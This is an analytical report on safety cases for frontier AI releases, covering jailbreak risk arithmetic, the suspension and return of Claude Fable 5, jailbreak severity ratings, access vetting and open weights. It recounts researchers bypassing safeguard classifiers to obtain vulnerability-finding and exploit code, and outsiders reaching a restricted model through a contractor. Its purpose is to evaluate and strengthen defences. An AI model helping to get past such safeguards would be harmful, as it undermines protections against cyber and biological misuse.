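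Conservative inputs protect against this, but their effects multiply. If the developer in the example keeps its assumption about attackers' patience but makes every other input worse by a factor of two, the estimate rises from 114 to about 2,400. Clymer and colleagues worry that an evaluation like this would be "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

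A developer can still safely use the calculation to compare two versions of the safeguards, since the most uncertain inputs largely cancel, and to decide which input to measure in the next experiment. It can also start from a risk limit and calculate how effective the safeguards must be, as Anterola and colleagues do. If the limit in the worked example were 50 added deaths a year, the safeguards would have to make an attack take about 2.6 times as long, rather than twice as long, and a red team can test whether they do.

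Using the risk estimate to pass or fail a release is harder to justify, but it is reasonable if the whole plausible range lies on one side of the limit. If the range includes the limit, the developer should report that the estimate is too uncertain to decide the matter, and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the release until the range no longer includes the limit.

A very strict risk limit makes this even harder. The hypothetical safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues set the limit at one in ten million a year. Righetti's central estimate is that an unprotected model with the abilities he describes would add a risk of nearly one in a hundred. Safeguards would have to remove all but about 0.001% of that risk, and no red-team exercise so far comes close to being able to show that they do.

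## How long does the evidence hold after release?

A red team tests one version of a model, using the techniques its members know at the time. After release, far more people attack the model, they learn from each other, and the developer keeps changing the product. As a result, the red team's findings become weaker evidence about the current risk.

After release, the number of users alone can make a successful attack much more likely. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of testing is consistent with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. If the model then gets 200 million users, and one in 100,000 of them spends five hours attacking it, they will spend 10,000 hours in total, enough to find ten at that rate.

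Attack techniques also improve. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported its 1,700-hour null result for its newer classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute developed a much stronger attack method. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes this as the start of "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". Anthropic's result still held for the people who took part, but it was no longer good evidence about the best attackers.

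Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 records that the company changed one set of safeguards within two days of the model's release. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it so that it would block fewer harmless questions. Staff checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful content. This check is useful, but it doesn't replace testing by people who try to evade the classifier.

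### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two forms of the same model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker gets roughly the help Opus 4.8 would give if the safeguards work, and something close to Mythos 5 if they fail completely.

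The evidence that the safeguards would work looked good. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported at launch that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff. The system card concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

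But according to CNAS, the system card also reported that the Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this jailbreak as universal.

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CNAS says the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

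The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. The administration described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

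Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Jacobs notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might invest another $20 billion.

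Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

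Much of this account comes from Anthropic, and press reports that repeat its claims do not confirm them independently.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Amazon researchers found a bypass, and the government then restricted the models | Anthropic and CNAS, which says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5 |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak before launch | Anthropic. FAR.AI's automated search in July also found none, but it used only a basic set of known attacks |
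| Weaker models could do the same things | Anthropic's own tests |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's own tests |
| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards | Anthropic and Jacobs |
| CAISI agrees that both are "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic's description of CAISI's view |

The government's decision to lift the controls suggests it was satisfied with the new safeguards, but it is weak evidence about any particular figure.

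Even if the 99% figure is right, it applies only to the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to block, not to variations on it. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, 70 attempts have about a 50% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring should detect 69 blocked requests. The safety case therefore depends on those two claims as well as on the 99% figure.

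### Did the bypass refute the safety case?

A narrow jailbreak does not refute the claim that testers found no universal jailbreak, or even the stronger claim that none exists. Anthropic never made the stronger claim. It said at launch that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

The bypass does count against claims about what the safeguards block. In a July post, Anthropic listed the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not stop. It rates finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as "low-risk", and the classifiers block many such requests only as a safety margin. It rates developing exploits as "high-risk" and intends to block it, with no exception for exploits that weaker models could write. So the vulnerability-finding fits Anthropic's description of a minor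 jailbreak, but the exploit code fits less well. The classifiers should have stopped that code under Anthropic's list, even though it may have been harmless in practice.

Narrow jailbreaks can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find, but each narrow one takes five. An attacker whose plan needs 40 narrow jailbreaks can find them all in 200 hours. A developer who reports only how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak leaves out this faster route.

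Anthropic's original case should therefore have been more specific about partial failures. It predicted that they would happen, but a reader also needs to know how many to expect, how much help each might give, and what the company would do about them. For example, it could have written something like this:

- We expect outsiders to find several bypasses a month that give no more help than Opus 4.8. We will patch each one within a week.
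- If a bypass gives more help than that on one kind of task, we will send all requests of that kind to Opus 4.8 until we have fixed it.
- If a bypass gives more help on several kinds of task, we will send all cyber requests to Opus 4.8 within 24 hours.

Anthropic and the government had to decide, while the model was offline, how serious a bypass must be. With a plan like this, they could instead have argued about which line of the plan applied to Amazon's report.

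Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if governments applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic is probably right, since the AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But a government that learns of a bypass in a model that is very good at hacking cannot immediately tell whether the bypass is narrow or the first sign of a broader weakness. A temporary restriction can be reasonable while testers find out, especially if it affects only the risky uses. The June directive affected every use, including those unrelated to hacking.

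### Rating a jailbreak

The industry responded by developing a common scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each of its member companies has published a safety framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In November 2026, the Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

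Imagine a bypass that gets a protected model to find flaws in one family of programs slightly faster than public tools can. A moderately skilled user can run it with occasional corrections. The researcher who found it needed two weeks and has told only the developer. A rater might score it as follows:

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | This bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 1 |
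| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

Severity is 1 + 1 = 2 and likelihood is 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 5 out of 12. The framework converts the total into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware does not report the cut-offs, but says that capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the result.

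The same bypass can score differently over time. If someone posts the method online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 7. If a free tool later does the same job just as well, capability gain falls to 0. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its ordinary policies and standard security ratings. Because scores can change, a rating needs a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison.

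A draft that Anthropic published in July uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, to show how a jailbreak's severity can change over time. A jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The draft also lets raters raise a jailbreak's severity above its calculated level, for example when there is no quick fix or when several jailbreaks are worse in combination, but never lower it.

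Adding up the scores can hide important differences between jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6 if it fully unlocks a model for many kinds of attack but only an expert with special access can find and use it. One that helps a little with a few similar tasks, and that most people can find and use, might also get 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. A state's hackers would care only about the first. Treating capability gain as a floor and a ceiling should help to separate the two, but developers should publish all four scores as well as the total.

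CNAS proposes a similar scale but adds a useful measure called depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out itself. The Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became more serious when it progressed from single exchanges to longer tasks, and none of the Forum's four scores clearly measures this change.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have scored 0 for capability gain. Outside testers could check this by giving the same tasks to other models. CNAS wants the US government to do this routinely, with CAISI and the National Security Agency receiving reports, reproducing each attack and testing it on models from several companies. (Whether a bypass matters less because other models can do the same is a separate question.)

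The framework is still a draft. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying on it.

Developers have begun to describe safeguards in terms of severity. In June, Anthropic mainly claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, says instead that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The new claim is more relevant to risk, but it could be true even if there are jailbreaks one level below critical. Fable 5.1 also lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of what counted as a bypass in June is now permitted.

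### Evidence from the released model

Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep red-teaming a model after release, so that new results can replace some of the ageing evidence. Each new result applies to the safeguards in use at the time, and testers can try new techniques as they appear. Anthropic has also promised to give the US government new safeguards to test after a significant jailbreak.

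Bug bounties and other reporting schemes reveal attacks that a developer's own testers missed. After the suspension, Anthropic invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and set up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give outside researchers better ways to report what they find. A slow or confusing reporting system will attract few reports even if the safeguards are weak, so a lack of reports is little evidence that the safeguards work. How quickly the developer fixed reported jailbreaks is more informative.

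Reports can also come from other companies. Meserole (2026) testified that the Forum has a private channel for sharing vulnerabilities and information about threats. This could help a developer patch a weakness in its own model before anyone exploits it.

Usage monitoring is the only one of these methods that can catch an attacker who tells nobody. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that staff can study jailbreaks, although some customers dislike the policy. But a month without detections is hard to interpret unless the developer knows what share of jailbreaks its monitoring misses. If it catches half of them, finding none is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to 3/0.5 = 6 successful jailbreaks a month. If it catches one in ten, the upper limit is 30.

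The developer can estimate this detection rate by having red-teamers secretly use known jailbreaks on the live system. The estimate will probably be too high for new jailbreaks, which the monitoring was not built to detect. It also does not measure how much harm each missed jailbreak caused.

A record of fast patches supports the claim that jailbreaks do not last long, but only if the patches also stop close variations. After each patch, the developer should give the original jailbreak to testers who have not seen the patch and measure how long they take to make it work again. If they need only ten minutes, the patch does little to delay attackers.

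### When to restrict access or review the case

All of these methods can reveal that the safeguards are failing, so the developer needs a rule for how to respond. It should write the rule before release, because afterwards the risk of losing customers gives it a reason to explain away bad news. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, which their response-time simulation suggests is fast enough for slow-moving harms.

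Anthropic has promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A company that waited for such an attack would act too late to prevent it. Anthropic also doesn't say in the promise when it would restrict access. A better rule would include a trigger that staff can observe before any harm occurs, a deadline, and the name of the person who must act.

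The developer must also be able to carry out the restriction. Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it shut out everyone. CNAS lists several intermediate steps, such as requiring users to verify their identity. A developer should build and rehearse at least one of these before launch.

Less urgent changes call for a review of the safety case, and the developer can set triggers for that too. For example:

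| What the developer tracks | When to review the case |
|---|---|
| Time the red team needs to find a jailbreak | It falls below the figure used in the risk estimate |
| Ratings of reported jailbreaks | One exceeds an agreed score, or several could work together |
| Serious attempts at misuse | There are more than the developer assumed |
| The model's abilities with new tools | They exceed the allowance in the original case |
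| Classifiers and their rules | Staff make a change that goes beyond routine patching |
| Who can use the model | The developer offers access to a new group |

Software could do part of this work. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, new red-team results change the evasion-cost curve, and the uplift model recalculates the risk. In the earlier worked example, if new tests found that the safeguards add only half as much time as before, the estimate would rise from 114 to 241 expected deaths a year. If the limit were 150, the system would alert staff the same day, and the rule for restricting access would apply.

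Automatic updates can make a risk figure look current when some of its inputs are old. Red-team results can arrive every week, but experts still estimate the number of attackers and the damage from a successful attack, and they might revise those estimates only once a year. The software would also miss any problem that nobody had thought to measure. For example, if Anthropic had tracked only universal jailbreaks, Amazon's report would not have changed Anthropic's figures.

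## How much does limiting access reduce the risk?

A developer that is unsure of its safeguards can strengthen them or let fewer people use the model. The scope of a release has five main parts, and each calls for different evidence.

| Part of the scope | What the safety case needs evidence about |
|---|---|
| Number of users | How many will attack the safeguards, and each one's chance of success |
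| Vetting | How often malicious applicants get through, and how easily outsiders can take over an approved account |
| Abilities and tools | What the model can do with the tools this group gets |
| Retraining | Whether the safeguards still work after users train the model on their own data |
| Weights | What attackers can do with no safeguards, for as long as copies exist |

A model's tools can change soon after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such an agent may be able to carry out more of a long attack than a chatbot, so red-team results for the chatbot don't automatically apply to it.

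Letting customers retrain a model is a problem even if the developer hosts it. The developer can still ban a customer, but the customer's training data may weaken the model's refusals and the classifiers that read its internal activity. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because patterns of internal activity differ between models, so a classifier tuned to the original might work badly on a retrained copy. The red team therefore needs the same retraining tools as customers.

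### The arithmetic of scale

If each person who tries has an independent 0.01% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one of *n* people finds one is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| People who try | Chance that someone finds a jailbreak | Average number who end up with one, if nobody shares | The same, if everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 6,300 |
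| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 100,000 |

If attackers share jailbreaks, one success gives the jailbreak to all of them. The 95 in the first row is an average over an about 10% chance that all 1,000 attackers get the jailbreak and an about 90% chance that none do. Cutting the number of attackers from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the average number with a jailbreak a hundredfold if nobody shares, but about a thousandfold if everyone does.

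No realistic red team could show that an attacker's chance of success is as low as 0.01%. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take 30,000 independent failures. If 300 testers all fail, the upper bound on each attacker's chance is 1%, and at that rate ten attackers have about a 10% chance of at least one success. A developer willing to accept that risk could use this test to justify a release that about ten people will attack, which might be enough for a small pilot but not for a public launch.

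### What vetting changes

Vetting turns away some of the people who would attack the model. If each attacker has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a jailbreak and 10,000 would have tried, vetting that stops 90% of them lowers the chance that anyone succeeds from 63% to 10%. If 100,000 would have tried, the same vetting still leaves a 63% chance. Vetting also limits the damage from a jailbreak that someone posts online, because people without an account can't use it.

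But developers often vet people so they can give them a model with fewer safeguards, and a malicious user who passes may not need a jailbreak. In the earlier worked example, an attempt with the unprotected model added 0.495 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 0.114 for the protected one. By those figures, giving vetted users the unprotected model adds less risk than releasing the protected model publicly only if vetting lets in fewer than 23 attackers for every 100 the public release would attract. A programme with a few hundred organisations should easily stay below that ratio. However, the few attackers who get in may be unusually capable, since a state's agents are better than novices at passing background checks.

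A developer could measure how well its vetting works by having testers apply under false pretences. If 30 testers apply and the developer rejects them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar applicants who would get through is still about 10%.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the programme began with about 50 partners, with about 150 more to follow in over 15 countries. In June, Anthropic replaced the preview with Mythos 5 for these partners while releasing Fable 5 to the public.

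Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it removes only the safeguards that get in the way of each approved group's work. Glasswing partners use the model without the cyber safeguards. A planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so a malicious virologist would get no extra help with hacking.

The announcement includes several test results for Fable 5's classifiers but no measure of how well Anthropic vets Mythos 5's users. This is a serious gap because, in cybersecurity, the safety case for Mythos 5 depends mainly on who has access. The US government also helped decide who had access when the models returned after the June suspension. The Decoder reported at the time that only US organisations with government approval could use Mythos 5, and that Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners.

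### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Applicants for either tier go through identity checks and make legal declarations about how they will use the model.

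The tiers make a large difference to what a model will do. The Astra system card gives these completion rates:

| Type of request | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attack a system to test its defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit demonstrates that a flaw is usable. Defenders write them to decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker could adapt one for an attack. For this kind of work, Blue removes most of the protection that refusals provide and relies on vetting users instead. Blue does not unlock everything, however. On a separate set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95%.

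Not all Blue users got these abilities at once. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that advanced cyber work would start with a small group of testers and reach Blue later. The testers include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them. The system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no change to these arrangements.

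OpenAI also narrows access for individual accounts. If it rates an account as high-risk, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from that account. To rely on this in a safety case, OpenAI would need to show how often it spots an attacker's account in time.

### Stolen accounts and malicious insiders

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, describes them as a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. Two weeks later they still had access, though they had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond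 the contractor's systems.

The group got in through a supplier, so even if Anthropic vetted its Glasswing partners very well, that didn't keep the group out. A safety case for a restricted release should count everyone who can reach the model, including contractors. It should also cover how quickly the developer would notice an intruder whose requests look harmless.

Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. This does little to stop a user from lending someone the key. OpenAI includes compromised accounts and unapproved uses in its threat model for Astra, and it continues to monitor trusted users and block the most dangerous kinds of help.

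Some users are also hard to count. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building the company's cyber models into security firms' products. OpenAI can vet each firm, but the firm's customers also benefit from the model. Companies that use OpenAI's models in their own products can label each request with the end user it came from, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole company. It would make sense to require these labels for models with reduced safeguards.

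Malicious intent is harder to check than identity. Someone who works at a real security company could pass every check, and their harmful requests would look much like their ordinary work. Monitoring is therefore least informative about the users who face the fewest safeguards. One remedy is to record which systems a user may test and block work on any others. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak customers set these limits themselves, which should prevent accidents but won't stop a customer who intends harm.

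### Releasing a model before assessing it

A footnote in Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to skip its usual capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access. The company's governance body must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability threshold. If that threshold is a critical capability level, the finding still requires a safety case.

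This argument is reasonable because if a release would be safe even with a dangerous model, the developer doesn't need to know whether the model is dangerous. But an untested model could be far above the threshold, so the safety case should assume the most capable model the developer could plausibly have built. It also has to show that the testers' accounts are secure, since the argument depends on nobody else having access.

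### Widening access without new evidence

In June, Axios pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient for a model like this to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic did have new evidence for that step, because it had built and tested new classifiers.

The growth of Glasswing is harder to justify in the same way. Suppose each partner gives 20 people access, so growing from 50 partners to 200 raises the number of people from 1,000 to 4,000. If each person has a 0.01% chance per year of misusing their account or losing control of it, the annual chance of at least one such incident rises from about 10% to 33%. Each new batch of partners may add very little risk, so a developer that considers them one at a time might never find a reason to stop. The developer should set a limit for the whole programme in advance.

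A trusted release also provides little evidence about attackers. Defenders who use the model at work will find false alarms and practical problems, but they aren't trying to cause harm, so several months without misuse would reveal little about what the public would do. Fortune reports that OpenAI will widen access to Astra's cyber abilities once it is confident that the model has "the right calibration". This condition is too vague for an outsider to judge when OpenAI should hold back. OpenAI could instead require that its monitoring catch a set share of simulated attacks by testers with trusted accounts.

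### The cost to defenders

Limiting access can also leave people less safe. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. A Tech Brew headline (2026) noted that the Discord group had got access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

A safety case that counts only the harm from misuse will always favor a narrower release. A developer that aims to limit total harm can also count the attacks that defenders prevent with the model, but it needs evidence for them. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. That shows the potential benefit, but someone still has to fix the flaws before attackers find them, so a count of serious flaws fixed would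 be better evidence.

Some defenders need money and training as well as permission to use a model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Fortune describes sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI, so the company also has a commercial reason to widen access. Reviewers should therefore check its claims about benefits as carefully as its claims about safeguards.

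This argument is weaker in biology. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of its own drug design work about ten times faster, so researchers without access may be missing a large benefit. But faster drug design does much less to stop a biological attack than a software patch does to stop a cyberattack.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes every limit on access. As Zhang explains, the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model, and attackers can remove the filters and the refusal training.

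Attackers also need to pay for evasion only once. If removing the refusals takes $10,000 of computing, the first attacker can pay that and post the altered model for everyone else to download. In the uplift model, the curve for the protected model soon matches the curve for the unprotected one. In the worked example, the added deaths would rise from 114 a year to 495, and the developer would have no way to respond.

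The safety case also no longer has a time limit. It has to cover every improvement anyone might make for as long as copies of the model exist, not just a year of improvements.

The most direct replacement for a safeguards argument is an inability argument, which claims that even the most dangerous version of the model is too weak to pose a serious risk. To test this claim, the developer removes the model's refusals, trains it to be as good as possible at the harmful task, and measures its performance. This standard is hard for a frontier model to meet. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical problems in biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. An inability argument for the open model is therefore hardly stronger than one for the closed model.

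A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to unlock. It then has to measure how much it would cost to teach the model the missing material. That cost must be more than the best-funded attacker in the threat model would pay, because one success is enough for everyone. Protections outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders, can support the case as well, since they work whatever has happened to the weights. (Whether it helps that attackers already have similar models is a separate question.)

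Google DeepMind can waive its recommended security level for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of open release "outweigh the risks". Unlike a safety case, this waiver does not require the company to show that the harm stays below a limit. But for models that reach a misuse threshold, its framework separately requires the remaining risk of an external release to be acceptable, which is difficult to show once users can remove the safeguards.

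A developer cannot take back released weights, so it would do well to host the model for several months first. It could then see how often people attempt serious misuse and what they manage to do, and use this evidence in its case for open release. The evidence would still not cover attackers who avoid hosted models because the developer can read their requests.

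## Should it count that comparable models are already available?

Strong safeguards and tight access limits achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. A developer may therefore want its safety case to take those models into account. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what attackers could already do with other tools, including other AI models. The argument that this risk is low goes like this:

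1. Attackers can already use another model.
2. That model is at least as capable of helping them cause the harm.
3. Its safeguards are no stronger.
4. People who would misuse the new model would otherwise misuse that one.
5. So the release adds little risk.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. In the earlier worked example, the protected model adds 114 expected deaths a year if attackers would otherwise have no AI model. If an equally capable and protected rival is already public, and every attacker would otherwise use it, the new release adds no expected deaths. If a fifth of attackers would otherwise use no model and the rest would use the rival, the release adds about 23 a year.

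### What the existing rules allow

Google DeepMind accepts this argument in two different forms. The summary of its release procedure says that if similarly capable models "have few mitigations", the marginal risk of a new release is probably low. In the detailed procedure, the condition is only that another company's model has reached the same capability threshold and has less effective safeguards. A rival model with only slightly weaker safeguards could meet the second condition but not the first.

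The company applies similar reasoning to theft of a model's weights. It may relax its recommended security level if public models with similar abilities have weaker security. This is harder to justify, because even if a rival's weights are easy to steal, attackers still face that rival's safeguards until someone steals them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a more detailed rule. If another developer releases a model with a dangerous level of ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that domain. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a rumour about a competitor's plans is not enough. Three conditions also apply:

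- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this rule. The conditions do prevent companies from taking turns undercutting each other. But if every developer followed the same rule, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful company in the industry.

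OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions apply only when OpenAI changes its requirements, so a rival's weak safeguards could affect an ordinary release decision without any public acknowledgement.

The rule may not last much longer. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was coming. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing version to Astra.

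The EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, instead uses comparable models to exempt developers from some evaluation and reporting. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer may skip independent evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers need not publish summaries of their safety work for models that are "similarly safe or safer". A developer can't justify weak safeguards under these exemptions by pointing to a dangerous rival, because the comparison has to be with a model that meets the standard.

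### What evidence the premises need

To show that the rival is as capable, the developer needs to run both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and amount of computing power. Finding no difference in their scores is not enough, because their true success rates may still differ. If each model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, treating the results as independent. The models may also solve different tasks. If only 50 of the 60 overlap, attackers can use the new model for ten tasks that the rival could not solve.

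A developer that wants to release its model benefits when a capability test understates what the model can do. If the test compares the model with a rival's, the developer also benefits from getting the rival model to perform as well as possible. But it usually can't switch off the rival's safeguards, so refusals may make the rival model look less capable than it is. An outside tester with similar access to both models could avoid most of these problems.

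The EU Code's test of similarity covers benchmark results and characteristics such as a model's architecture, but the Code acknowledges that developers typically have this information only about their own models, or possibly about open ones. Developers who make a marginal-risk argument about a competitor's closed model face the same difficulty.

To compare safeguards, the same red team should attack both models with the same harmful requests for the same number of hours. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a useful start. It lists the average cost of a universal jailbreak as $58 for one model and over $14,200 for another. But a developer must compare both capability and safeguards against the same rival model. A developer who cites one company's model for its ability and another's for its weak safeguards has not shown that attackers can already get dangerous help easily.

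The hardest premise to test is that attackers would switch to another model. Companies could compare records of banned users to see how often the same people turn up elsewhere. Researchers could also give volunteers a harmless task that one model always refuses, then record how many finish it with another model and how long that takes. Someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack would probably try a second chatbot, but they might be less willing to rent hardware and set up an open-weight model, especially if they know little about AI.

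### How far behind are open models?

An open-weight model is the most reliable comparison, because attackers can remove most of its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. The developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it at any time. If another developer had relied on Fable 5 as a comparison in its safety case, that part of the argument would have failed when Anthropic suspended the model in June.

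The open-model lag is the time it takes for an open model to match the abilities of the best closed one. During that time, a developer can't argue that a frontier release adds little risk by pointing to open models, because they are less capable. Once open models catch up, the closed model's safeguards stop only those attackers who can't or won't switch to an open one.

The lag therefore limits how much good the safeguards can do. In the worked example, they reduce the added deaths from 495 to 114 a year, saving 381 lives annually. If an equally capable open model arrives after six months and every attacker switches to it, the safeguards save about 190 lives in total. A one-year lag would double that. The delay also gives society time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening more DNA orders, and these measures still help after the open model arrives.

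Open models' lag behind closed ones on general benchmarks only roughly predicts their lag in a dangerous ability. On practical biology questions, for example, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's frontier closed model. A safety case should therefore use the lag on the harmful task, measured after testers have tried to improve the open model as an attacker would.

### The comparison with Fable 5

Anthropic made a version of this argument about Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 spotted the flaws in Amazon's report, and eight models could write the exploit code.

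The comparison is good evidence for the narrow claim that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, so an attacker might have got the same help without bypassing the safeguards or even switching accounts.

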